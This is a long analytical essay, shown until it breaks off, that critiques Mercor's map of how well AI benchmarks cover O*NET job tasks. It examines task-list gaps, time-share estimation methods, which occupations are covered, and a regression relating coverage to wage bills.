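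The coverage figures in Wang and colleagues' results table appear to count whole job families and whole categories of activity, although GPT-5 tagged the prompts with detailed paths. This is an inference from the table's arithmetic. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/23 or 1/41. For example, 56.5% is 13/23, and 85.4% is 35/41. O*NET has 23 job families, including the military one that Mercor's map omits, and it sorts work activities, which Wang and colleagues use as their list of skills, into 41 categories.

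If the inference is right, GDPval alone reached 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%), and the other 42 benchmarks added only two more. The 56.5% should then be compared with Mercor's 73% of job families. At that level, Mercor finds more coverage than Wang and colleagues, even though it uses fewer benchmarks and requires five prompts per task.

The difference is only three families, 16 against 13, and several things could explain it. Wang and colleagues tagged only a sample of their prompts. Mercor looked for benchmarks in different fields. The two judges may also differ in how readily they accept a match. A few tags could determine whether a family is counted.

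Counting such broad categories can also hide how unevenly the prompts are spread, because an activity with a handful of prompts counts the same as one with thousands. The benchmarks reach 35 of the 41 activities, but Wang and colleagues found that the prompts were heavily concentrated on a few, especially getting information and working with computers.

Coverage percentages are comparable only at the same level of detail. BenchmarkList divides all work into 66 job categories, so its figures should not be compared with Mercor's shares of tasks, occupations or families.

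### What O*NET's list leaves out

Mercor's 4.9% is a share of 18,797 tasks, a total that matches the number of rows in release 30.0 of the O*NET database. The choice of release hardly affects the result. The 924 covered tasks would be 4.8% of the 19,259 tasks in O*NET 26.1 and 4.9% of the 18,838 in O*NET 31.0.

It matters more whether any release describes American work completely. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticizes O*NET for infrequent updates and small survey samples. The sample rows in the *Task Statements* file, which cover survey researchers, are based on answers from 25 or 26 people. O*NET's staff also treat the list as unfinished. They keep new and revised statements for future surveys in a separate file, *Emerging Tasks*, based on workers' feedback, research into new technologies and information from professional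 associations.

In *TaskNet*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab working paper first released on 26 October 2026, Wang, Haupt and colleagues checked the list against workers' own accounts of their jobs. (The lead author, Jennifer Wang, is not the Wang whose tagging procedure Mercor follows.) The researchers used an interview system to collect 2,726 task reports from 132 workers in six occupations, then combined similar reports into 202 general statements. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*.

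Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 revised existing tasks. O*NET's analysts accepted all 202, but this doesn't mean they have added the statements to the public database (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*).

O*NET also lists tasks that TaskNet lacks. TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's 118 tasks for the six occupations, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of these may be tasks that few people still do, which would mean O*NET's list is too long. Others may be real but uncommon tasks that the interviews, an average of 22 per occupation, missed.

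The researchers also tested both lists on descriptions of work that they had not used to build TaskNet.

| Descriptions of work | Covered by TaskNet | Covered by O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from other workers | 89% | 79% |
| Activities in employers' job postings | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The ten-point lead in the first row probably overstates TaskNet's advantage, because the reports came from the same kind of interview used to build its list. Job postings are a more independent test, and there the lead is only 2.3 points. Postings are biased too, since employers advertise the duties they want applicants to notice and may leave out routine ones. Both tests still found work that neither list includes.

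The tasks missing from O*NET also seem to be less common than their number suggests. They make up 39% of TaskNet's statements, but O*NET missed only 21% of the tasks that the other workers reported.

A longer task list would increase the denominator in Mercor's coverage figure. Adding the 79 missing tasks to the 118 listed for the six occupations makes their list 67% longer. If every occupation had the same gap, the full list would grow from 18,797 to about 31,400 tasks. If benchmarks tested none of the added tasks, the 924 covered tasks would be 2.9% of the total instead of 4.9%. This is only an illustration, because six occupations can't represent all 923, and benchmarks may already test some of the missing tasks.

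AI is creating some of the missing work. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, in a research post, traced five new or changed tasks to the use of AI. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Existing benchmarks might well test some of the software tasks.

Adding tasks to the list could raise the count of covered occupations above 208 but could not lower it, because no occupation would lose a covered task. The effect of revising a task is less predictable, because the judge relies on the wording of each task statement and might match different prompts to a new version.

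Mercor may have contributed to TaskNet as well as written about it. Mercor's listing *Software Developer* is for an "O*NET Occupation Study", which suggests that the company recruited workers for this kind of research but doesn't prove a link to TaskNet.

### Tasks that are too broad

A task list can include all the work in an occupation and still describe it too vaguely to show what a benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that this is true of AI research. The closest occupation in O*NET is Computer and Information Research Scientists, which has 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

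Epoch AI proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the cycle of research. The category for running experiments and systems, for example, has separate subcategories for monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping public AI services reliable. Epoch AI also rates how much of each task current AI automates, from 0 to 5, where 0 means AI adds nothing and 5 means it works with little or no human involvement. Both the list and the ratings are a first attempt, based on published work and brainstorming rather than a survey of researchers.

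The same benchmarks can give very different coverage when the list of tasks is more detailed. Suppose 30 prompts match O*NET's broad task about hardware and software. Coverage of that work is 100%. If ten narrower tasks replaced the broad one and each matched three prompts, none would reach the five needed to count as covered, and coverage would be zero. If all 30 prompts were about two of the narrower tasks, coverage would be 20%, and the list would show which eight tasks still had no test.

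Splitting one occupation into finer tasks would barely change the total for the economy, since even sixty tasks are only 0.3% of the full list. Doing this for every occupation could change the total a lot, but it would also give the judge many more similar tasks to confuse.

Epoch AI's rule was to split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Some of O*NET's broader tasks for lawyers would be split under that rule. For example, "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents" includes both simple wills and patent applications, but on Mercor's map five prompts about wills are enough for the whole task to count as covered.

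## How much working time the covered tasks take

The covered tasks make up 4.9% of all tasks but roughly 10% of working hours. A count of tasks gives a duty that fills most of the day the same weight as one that takes ten minutes a month. Mercor calculated the share of hours using time shares from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

Counting tasks and counting the hours spent on them can give very different results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with AI exposure, a rating of whether a language model could greatly shorten the time a task takes.

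| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage Therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and Conservation Workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists spend little of their day on exposed tasks such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Actuaries have many tasks with low exposure, such as negotiating contract terms and testifying before public agencies, but they spend most of their time analyzing statistics and calculating premiums. Benchmark coverage can mislead in the same way, because a benchmark of record-keeping might cover several of a massage therapist's tasks but very little of their working time.

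O*NET's own ratings are a poor measure of how much time tasks take. Barbers, for example, rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important, though cutting hair surely takes much longer. Whether O*NET classes a task as core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time per task.

### Frequency times length

The daily time a task takes is the number of times a worker does it per day multiplied by the length of one instance. Five half-hour meetings a week, for example, take half an hour a day. O*NET has data on how often workers do a task but not on how long each instance takes.

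The frequencies come from O*NET's surveys, in which workers choose one of seven categories for each task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert "hourly or more" to seven times a day, "several times daily" to two and "daily" to one. Rarer categories become fractions, adjusted for the hours and weeks that people in the occupation work. A task's frequency is the average over all workers in the occupation, counting those who don't do the task as zero. Dental hygienists, for example, clean deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and run community health clinics 0.001 times a day.

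A count of seven times a day is too low for some tasks. A customer service representative who takes 60 calls of four minutes each spends four hours on the phone. If the method counts only seven calls, each would have to last about 34 minutes to fill the same four hours.

Multiplying a task's average frequency by its average length can also give the wrong total. Suppose one worker handles six insurance claims a day at half an hour each, and another handles two at an hour and a half each. Both spend three hours on claims. The average frequency is four and the average length is one hour, so multiplying them gives four hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but O*NET has no data that links individual workers' speed to how often they do a task.

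They first asked a language model how long each task takes, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. They then asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once. The model compared every pair of tasks within an occupation, or 190 pairs for an occupation with 20 tasks. They told it to ignore how often tasks are done and to assume that the worker had no help from generative AI. For a long project, such as writing a book, doing the task once meant a day's progress.

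The researchers discarded pairs that the model called equal or could not decide, along with answers it gave a probability below 70%. They combined the remaining answers into a ranking with the Copeland method, a voting rule that scores each task by its wins and losses against the others. The rankings for all 876 occupations in the study cost $250.

### Turning a ranking into hours

A ranking may show that drafting a contract takes longer than answering an email, but it doesn't give the number of hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues get the hours from a linear program, a method that finds the numbers that make some quantity as large as possible while meeting a set of linear conditions. For a single occupation, the program is:

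**Maximize** w(longest) − w(shortest)

**subject to**

- Σₜ fₜ wₜ = 7
- wᵢ ≥ wⱼ + ε, whenever task i is the next longer task after task j in the ranking
- wₜ ≥ 0 for every task t

Here, fₜ is the number of times a day that workers do task t, and wₜ is the length of one instance in hours, which the program has to find. Σₜ means the sum over all the occupation's tasks, and w(longest) and w(shortest) are the lengths of the longest and shortest tasks in the ranking. ε (epsilon) is the minimum gap, in hours, between neighboring tasks in the ranking.

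The first condition requires the tasks to fill a seven-hour day. The researchers chose seven hours instead of eight to leave time for breaks, lunch, commuting and tasks that O*NET doesn't list. A task's time share is fₜwₜ divided by 7. The original version solves for all occupations at once by maximizing the sum of their differences, but it gives the same result because no condition links two occupations.

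Many sets of lengths could meet these conditions. The program picks the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks, because the researchers expect this difference to be large in most occupations. Since any time given to another task leaves less for the longest one, the program gives each of the others the least its rank allows: zero for the shortest, ε for the next, 2ε for the one after that, and so on. The longest task gets the rest.

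### What the gap does

In an invented job with three tasks, the worker answers emails seven times a day, writes a summary once a day and carries out an inspection every other day, or 0.5 times a day. The ranking from shortest to longest is email, summary, inspection. The table shows the program's solution for two values of ε.

| Task | Times a day | Length if ε = 0.5 hours | Time share | Length if ε = 3.5 hours | Time share |
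|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 7 | 0 hours | 0% | 0 hours | 0% |
| Summary | 1 | 0.5 hours | 7% | 3.5 hours | 50% |
| Inspection | 0.5 | 13 hours | 93% | 7 hours | 50% |

With the smaller gap, emails take no time and the summary takes half an hour. This leaves 6.5 hours a day for inspections, which happen every other day, so each one lasts 13 hours. With the larger gap, the summary must take at least 3.5 hours, which leaves only half the day for inspections. A benchmark that tested only the inspection would cover 93% of this job's hours in the first case and 50% in the second, even though the frequencies and the ranking are the same.

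A 13-hour inspection is longer than a working day, even though GPT-5.2 had to treat one instance as no more than a day's progress. The program has no upper limit on length. A seven-hour limit would change the first solution to the second, even with the smaller gap.

In this example, 3.5 hours is also the largest gap that fits. With a gap of four hours, the tasks would need at least zero, four and eight hours, or eight hours a day in total. When the conditions can't all hold, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop ranking constraints, starting with those for the shortest task, until the program has a solution. Here, dropping the constraint on emails would be enough, and the inspection would then take up all the time.

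Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they considered "nontrivial values" of the gap ε but don't give the numbers. They have released their code, so others can rerun it with different gaps. Even a small gap may be too large for a long task list. If an occupation has 20 tasks and workers do each once a day, the largest gap that fits is about two minutes. The researchers had to drop ranking constraints for at least one task in 64% of occupations.

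### How much freedom the conditions leave

The program's preference for a large difference matters most when the gap is small. With a gap of half an hour, each email in the invented job could also take 20 minutes, each summary 2 hours 20 minutes and each inspection 4 hours 40 minutes. Each task would then take up a third of the day. With a gap of 3.5 hours, no other solution exists.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that, for real occupations, there is little freedom in how working time can be divided among tasks. For each occupation, they searched for the solution that met the same conditions but differed most from their own. The largest difference averaged 1.5 hours, against a seven-hour day, but reached 6.05 hours in one occupation. When they instead made the time shares as even as possible, the distribution of AI exposure across occupations hardly changed.

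The 1.5 hours is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences across tasks, rather than the amount of time that moves between them. If only two tasks differ, a distance of 1.5 means that about 1.1 hours move from one to the other. If 20 tasks all differ by the same amount, about 3.4 hours move, nearly half the workday. The 1.5 figure comes from the most extreme alternatives the researchers found, so most others would be closer.

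A narrow range shows that the conditions largely determine the answer, but the conditions could be wrong. The invented job has only one solution with a gap of 3.5 hours, and that solution is no more likely to be true than the others. The researchers also tried four probability cutoffs for GPT-5.2's answers and chose 70% because it gave the narrowest range and the best correlation with earlier estimates by Tamkin and McCrory, who had asked a language model directly for time shares. Because of this tuning, the final correlation of 0.55 with those estimates is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

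### The check with workers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked workers in five occupations to compare how long their own tasks take. They recruited 86 people online and kept the 52 who passed checks of attention, comprehension and consistency. Each worker compared pairs of tasks and could then correct the resulting ranking. The researchers combined the rankings for each occupation and compared them with the order of task lengths in the program's solution.

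| Occupation | Workers | Program and combined ranking | Average worker and combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The last two columns give Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.50 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and 0.66 means 83%. The correlation for customer service representatives was not quite statistically significant.

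The program's ranking matched the combined ranking about as closely as a typical worker's did, which is good evidence that it puts office tasks in a sensible order. The study included no manual occupations. It also tested only the order of task lengths, so the program could rank every task correctly and still give the longest one far too many hours.

The researchers didn't compare the final time shares with how workers actually spend their days, because they expected it to be hard to tell errors in the method from real differences between workers. But Mercor's calculation needs only averages, so researchers could test the time shares directly by averaging time diaries from enough workers in each of a few occupations.

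Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues only spot-checked the frequencies, since they assume that O*NET's data are correct. Mercor, however, says it is building a "new, more accurate version of O*NET" in its job listing *Lawyer — O*NET Occupation Study*, which offers lawyers $73 an hour to describe their daily work. If Mercor also asked them how long each task takes, it could replace the estimated lengths with reported ones.

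### Frequent tasks or long ones

A simpler method uses only the frequencies. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) assumes that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time, so a task that accounts for a tenth of everything a worker does gets a tenth of the time. Across the roughly 12,500 tasks with usable survey data, the paper found that an occupation's top three tasks take about 31% of its time on average.

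In the invented job, this method would assign 82% of working time to emails, 12% to summaries and 6% to inspections. The linear program assigned 93% or 50% to inspections, depending on the gap. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to tasks that are rare but long.

The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues may have the opposite fault. They compared the rankings of tasks by their time shares and by O*NET's frequencies, and found a significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 was −0.32, so more frequent tasks tended to get less time. This may be right for actuaries, who can spend days on one analysis, but it would be surprising for cashiers, whose work is mostly short sales.

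The choice of method could affect Mercor's result because benchmarks of professional work, such as GDPval and APEX-Agents, tend to use long assignments. If the tasks these benchmarks cover are also long and infrequent, the time shares Mercor used may overstate the covered hours. The untested share would then be above 90% under Bouquet and Sheffi's method. Mercor could calculate the share both ways and publish the range.

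### From time shares to the 90%

Time shares describe how workers in one occupation divide their day. A figure for the whole economy also has to take account of how many people work in each occupation. Mercor writes on its main page only that it combined its coverage estimates with the time shares, so the following formula is a reconstruction:

H = (Σₒ Nₒ Σₜ cₒₜ sₒₜ) / Σₒ Nₒ

H is the share of working hours spent on covered tasks. Nₒ is the number of workers in occupation o, and sₒₜ is the share of their time spent on task t. The term cₒₜ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 otherwise. The inner sum gives the covered share of one occupation's time, and the outer sum averages this over all workers. The untested share is 1 − H.

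Suppose the economy had only two occupations. One has 100 workers who spend 40% of their time on covered tasks, and the other has 300 workers and no covered tasks. H would be 40 divided by 400, or 10%.

The formula uses the same number of hours for every worker. Mercor assumes a 40-hour week when it calculates each occupation's total pay, so it may have done the same here. This would give too much weight to occupations with many part-time workers.

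Covered tasks make up 4.9% of tasks but take about 10% of hours. They may take longer than other tasks in the same occupation, or the covered occupations may employ more people than average. About 22% of the tasks in the 208 covered occupations are covered. If those tasks took an average amount of time, the occupations would have to employ about 46% of workers for the covered tasks to reach 10% of hours. If the occupations were of average size, they would employ 22.5% of workers, and the covered tasks would have to take about 44% of those workers' time. Occupation size probably explains at least part of the difference, because Mercor also finds that benchmarks tend to cover occupations with a large total wage bill.

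### How far the 90% could be off

Large errors in the time shares would change the 90% untested share only moderately, because the covered share is small. If covered tasks took 50% more time than estimated, the untested share would be 85%. If they took half the estimated time, it would be 95%. The 715 occupations without covered tasks add no covered hours, however their workers divide the day. The doubling from 4.9% to 10% is much less certain, because it would disappear if covered tasks took half the estimated time.

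The 90% figure also depends on what Mercor means by "little or no coverage". If the phrase includes tasks with one to four prompts, then tasks with no prompts take up less than 90% of working hours. Mercor could calculate their share by changing the threshold to one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had enough data to estimate time shares for 876 occupations and 17,525 tasks, while the map has 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor must have left out the other 47 occupations or filled in their time shares some other way. If it left them out and they employ 5% of workers, the untested share for all 923 would be between 85.5%, if benchmarks covered all the work in those 47, and 90.5%, if they covered none of it. The true effect of leaving them out is probably much smaller, since they are unlikely to be so different from the rest.

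Work that O*NET doesn't list is harder to account for. The program subtracts an hour for breaks and unlisted tasks, then divides the rest of the day among the listed tasks. In the TaskNet study of six occupations, O*NET's list missed 21% of the tasks that workers reported. If unlisted work took 21% of all working time and benchmarks tested none of it, the covered share would fall from 10% to 7.9%. The effect would probably differ between occupations. Nordqvist reports that when the TaskNet researchers recalculated AI exposure with their fuller list, some estimates rose and others fell.

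## Which jobs are covered and which are missed

Benchmarks cover most occupations in a few office fields and hardly any in manual work. Coverage is also low in some job families that work mostly at desks, so physical work can't explain the whole gap. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated the share of jobs in each family that people could do entirely from home. The table shows these estimates beside Mercor's counts.

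| Job family | Covered occupations | Share covered | Jobs people could do from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer & Math | 29 of 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Community Service | 10 of 14 | 71% | 37% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% | 97% |
| Business & Financial | 33 of 48 | 69% | 88% |
| Office & Admin | 21 of 51 | 41% | 65% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% | 87% |
| Architecture & Eng | 19 of 56 | 34% | 61% |
| Arts & Media | 13 of 40 | 33% | 76% |
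| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% | 28% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% | 54% |
| Education & Library | 9 of 62 | 15% | 98% |
| Healthcare Practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% | 5% |
| Ten other families | 15 of 382 | 4% | 0% to 26% |

The twelve named families contain 193 of the 208 covered occupations. The last column is a share of jobs, so larger occupations count for more, while Mercor counts every occupation equally.

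Education & Library has the widest gap between the share of jobs that can be done from home and the share of occupations with a covered task, which is 15%. Dingel and Neiman's method classed 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which they thought sensible because so many schools were teaching remotely in April 2020. When they rated occupations by their own judgement instead, the figure for the family was 85%, still far above 15%.

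Part of the reason may be that O*NET splits some job families more finely than others, so they need more benchmarks to reach the same share. It lists college teachers of law, economics and many other subjects as separate occupations, so prompts about teaching economics might cover only one of them. It also lists many medical specialties separately, while APEX-1 tests only primary care.

Community Service has the opposite pattern. Only 37% of its jobs could be done from home, yet 10 of its 14 occupations count as covered. Social workers spend much of their time with clients, but they also write reports and plans, and five prompts about one such document would be enough for the occupation to count as covered.

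### Physical work

The ten other families are construction; farming, fishing and forestry; food preparation; cleaning and groundskeeping; production; installation and repair; transportation; healthcare support; personal care; and protective services. Six of them have no covered occupations, so all 15 covered occupations are in the other four. Some of the 15 may be desk jobs that the classification places among manual ones. Medical transcriptionists, for example, belong to healthcare support.

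Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's surveys of working conditions and activities to decide which jobs people could do from home. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or operating vehicles or machinery was very important to the job. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of all wages.

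The 37% is an upper bound because the method counts only clear obstacles to working from home and leaves out many others that would make it difficult. Dingel and Neiman's own ratings gave 32%. Reclassifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower the 37% by about six percentage points.

These estimates help show how much of the untested 90% of hours could be physical work. If all jobs had equal hours and all the covered work, about 10% of hours, were in jobs that people could do from home, untested work in those jobs would still make up 27% of all hours, or 22% with the lower estimate. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the untested hours. The true share is probably higher, because some covered work must be in other jobs. Those other jobs also include desk work, such as nurses' record-keeping, so not all the untested hours in them are physical.

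Counting tasks gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues found 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve computer use. Even if all 924 tasks that benchmarks cover involved computer use, they would make up only 16% of that total.

Benchmarks of physical work exist, but they are hard to place on a map like Mercor's. Wang and colleagues searched for robotics benchmarks and included two in their study. Many others test basic movements, such as grasping and pushing, that are too elementary to match to a job task. Some show the robot a picture of the goal instead of written instructions, so a language model has no text to match. Where written instructions exist, they are often as simple as "pick up trash". Mercor's procedure also matches text, so its low counts for manual work may reflect the method as well as a shortage of tests.

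### How Mercor relates coverage to pay

Mercor thinks the pattern follows the money. Mercor writes that its map suggests the AI community is "focusing on the largest labor markets first". The evidence is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. Each O*NET task is one observation, and the outcome is whether at least five prompts match it. In its usual form, the model Mercor describes is:

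ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·E + c·ln(W)

Here, p is the probability that a task is covered, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. E is 1 if the task has high AI exposure and 0 if low. W is the occupation's wage bill, and ln is the natural logarithm. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. A positive c means that, of two tasks with the same exposure tag, the one in the occupation with the larger wage bill is more likely to be covered.

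Because the model uses the logarithm of the wage bill, each tenfold increase in the wage bill multiplies the odds of coverage by the same factor. If c were 0.5, an invented value, that factor would be about 3.2. A task with a 2% chance of coverage in an occupation with a $500 million wage bill would then have a 6% chance at $5 billion and a 17% chance at $50 billion.

Mercor calculates wage bills from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates of employment and mean pay. LawFuel's *Average Lawyer Salary 2026* (2026) reports the Bureau's May 2024 figures for lawyers as about 747,750 people with a mean wage of $182,760. That gives a wage bill of about $137 billion, well above $50 billion, the last label on the axis of Mercor's chart. The true total is higher because the Bureau's figures mostly exclude self-employed people, such as lawyers with their own practices.

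### What the exposure tag measures

The exposure tags come from a study of how language models might affect jobs. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, sorted tasks into three groups:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a language model by itself could cut the time by at least half at the same quality.
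- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model by itself could not do this, but software built on it could.

"The same quality" means that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Using the rubric, human annotators put about 15% of tasks in E1 and 47% in E1 or E2, while GPT-4 put 14% in E1 and 56% in E1 or E2.

Mercor reduces the three groups to two but doesn't say on its main page where E2 goes. The high-exposure group includes about half of tasks if E2 is counted, and about a seventh if it isn't. The tags are also more reliable when E2 counts as exposed, because the annotators and GPT-4 then agreed 82.1% of the time, against about 50% by chance. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether something was E1, but chance agreement was about 75% because both chose E1 so rarely.

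The ratings are also judgements from 2023, when the researchers had GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4 in mind. The annotators knew language models well but often lacked experience in the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues list this as a weakness.

Mercor includes exposure to compare tasks that language models could help with about equally, but its tag has only two values, so the comparison is rough. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tends to rise with an occupation's pay but hardly varies with the number of people in it. Even among tasks that Mercor tags as highly exposed, those in better-paid occupations may therefore be more exposed. Some of the apparent effect of the wage bill could be an effect of exposure.

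### What the error bars mean

Each point on Mercor's chart is a probability estimated by the regression, and the bar shows its 95% confidence interval. Tasks from the same occupation are not independent. For example, all 22 lawyers' tasks have the same wage bill, and a single legal benchmark may cover several of them. Mercor therefore clusters the standard errors by occupation group, which allows results within a group to be related and usually widens the bars.

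If each occupation had 20 tasks and the outcomes of any two of them had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for the effect of the wage bill would be about 2.2 times as large as if the tasks were independent. Mercor doesn't say on its main page how broad its occupation groups are. If they are the 22 job families, the error bars may still be too narrow, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups.

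The intervals are "pointwise", so the 95% confidence applies to each point separately, and confidence that the whole curve lies within the bars is lower. The intervals also don't include uncertainty about the LLM judge's tags or Mercor's choice of 29 benchmarks. Choosing a different 29 could move the whole curve outside the bars.

### Lawyers, legal secretaries and court clerks

Mercor illustrates the trend by contrasting lawyers with legal secretaries. Their tasks have similar AI exposure, but the benchmarks barely cover legal secretaries. The benchmarks also barely cover court clerks, whose tasks are similarly exposed. Mercor adds that smaller, middle-income office jobs in general appear to have too little coverage.

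The regression is better evidence that benchmarks miss "smaller" occupations than that they miss "middle-income" ones. A wage bill combines the number of workers with their pay, so an occupation with 100,000 people earning $200,000 each has the same $20 billion wage bill as one with 500,000 people earning $40,000 each. The model gives tasks in both the same probability of coverage if their exposure tags match. To find out whether middle-income jobs are covered less, Mercor would need to include pay as a separate variable.

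The model also can't show a dip in the middle of the curve, with high coverage for very small and very large occupations and low coverage in between. It has a single term for the wage bill, so the estimated probability can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat. A plot of the actual share of covered tasks at each level of wage bill would show whether the smooth curve fits.

### Do the largest labor markets come first?

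The map shows benchmarks at one moment, so it cannot show whether large occupations were tested first. To find out, Mercor would have to add the date of each benchmark and check whether tests of large occupations appeared before tests of small ones. The map shows only that tasks in occupations with large wage bills are more likely to be covered now, which could have several other explanations.

Mercor's own selection may contribute to the trend. It favored benchmarks of economically valuable work, so its list could lean towards large labor markets even if benchmark makers had ignored market size. GDPval could also strengthen the trend if it is among the 29 benchmarks, because OpenAI chose its occupations by total pay. That would be a real example of a developer starting with large labor markets, but one company's decision doesn't show what the wider AI community is doing.

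Mercor's own APEX benchmarks could have a similar effect because they mostly test well-paid fields, and high pay raises an occupation's wage bill even when the occupation employs few people. Mercor could measure both effects by running the regression without APEX, without GDPval and without either.

The LLM judge could also create part of the trend if it usually picks the better-known occupation when a prompt fits two. Occupations with large wage bills are often better known, so these errors would make coverage rise with the wage bill. Hiding occupation names from the judge would test this. If the curve flattened, the judge's bias would explain part of the trend.

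Difficulty may matter more than market size. Benchmark makers usually want prompts that the best models fail, and Mercor left out saturated benchmarks. Filling in a standard court form may be too easy for the benchmarks that remain, unlike drafting a complex contract. If better-paid occupations have harder tasks, coverage would rise with pay even if nobody considered market size. Adding saturated benchmarks to the regression would test this and might reduce the contrast between lawyers and legal secretaries.

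### Work that is easy to test

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, "methodological convenience". They argue that benchmark makers favor work whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check. Programming is the obvious example, because a computer can run the code against tests.

The researchers' evidence is that the prompts in their 43 benchmarks are spread unevenly across occupations. A summary of the study, *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, puts 8,622 of the 19,179 examples (45%) in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 7.6% of US employment. The total is larger than the 10,288 prompts the researchers sampled, probably because the study counts a prompt once in each occupational family it fits.

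| Job family | Digital share of work | Examples in the 43 benchmarks | Share of examples | Covered occupations on Mercor's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | about 270 | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture & Eng | 71% | about 130 | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | about 60 | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Most of the work in all three job families is digital, and Wang and colleagues identify management as highly valuable work that benchmarks neglect. If benchmark makers chose work only by its economic value, management should have far more than 1.4% of the examples. This is good evidence against a strong version of Mercor's reading.

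Wang and colleagues measured where the examples are but not how easy each kind of work is to test, so their results are weaker evidence that researchers choose work for convenience. AI researchers may also write programming benchmarks because they know programming best or want help with their own work. Wang and colleagues note that better software skills could speed up work in many other fields.

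Convenience would explain why Computer & Math has the highest coverage of any family in Mercor's results. It explains the contrast between lawyers and legal secretaries less well, because preparing a document from a template is easier to specify and check than giving sound legal advice. Difficulty or the judge's preferences seem more likely to explain that contrast.

Both studies can be right about their own data. Wang and colleagues count examples, so thousands of programming prompts dominate their results. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks in each family and counts a task as covered however many prompts it has. Benchmarks could therefore concentrate heavily on programming and still tend, within each family, to test the occupations with the largest wage bills.

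The 43 benchmarks had only about 60 legal examples, while Harvey LAB alone has 1,749 prompts. Including or omitting Harvey LAB could therefore considerably change the coverage of lawyers' tasks, and with it the estimated effect of their large wage bill.

### How to separate the explanations

Mercor could repeat its regression on Wang and colleagues' 43 benchmarks, which were not selected for economic value. If coverage still rose with the wage bill, Mercor's selection could not be the only cause. Mercor would need to tag every prompt in those benchmarks, since the original study used only samples. The comparison would also mix older and newer benchmarks, so a weaker trend could mean either that Mercor's selection had created the original trend or that benchmark makers' priorities had changed.

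To test whether convenience explains coverage, Mercor could ask people who have not seen the map to rate how easily a benchmark maker could specify each task in writing and check the result. It could then add this rating to the regression and compare occupations within the same job family. If the effect of the wage bill nearly disappeared, convenience would be a better explanation than market size. If the effect hardly changed, convenience might still explain why programming dominates, but not why coverage rises with the wage bill.

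The easiest test would use data Mercor already has. The logarithm of the wage bill is the logarithm of employment plus the logarithm of the mean wage, and Mercor's model gives both the same coefficient. Estimating a separate coefficient for each would show which one matters. If benchmark makers choose large labor markets, coverage should rise with employment among occupations with similar pay. If coverage rises only with pay, the more likely causes are the professions that APEX tests and the difficulty of well-paid work. Even if coverage rises only with employment, the cause could be a bias in the judge toward well-known occupations.

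## What coverage does and does not show about AI's abilities

Mercor concludes from the 90% figure that it is "very hard to know" how good AI models are at the work Americans do. This is a conclusion about ability, but the map measures only coverage. For lawyers' drafting of documents, people could make four different claims:

- Benchmarks test the task.
- A model scores well on those prompts.
- The model could draft documents for a law firm's real clients, even when their instructions are incomplete.
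- Law firms have AI do this drafting instead of lawyers.

The map gives direct evidence only that benchmarks test a task, not that AI can do it reliably or that firms will use AI for it. A model may do well on complete instructions and badly on vague ones, and a firm may decide not to use even a very good model. Firms could also automate work that no benchmark tests if they have tried the model on it themselves.

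### The assumption behind Mercor's argument

Mercor's argument seems to be:

1. Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.
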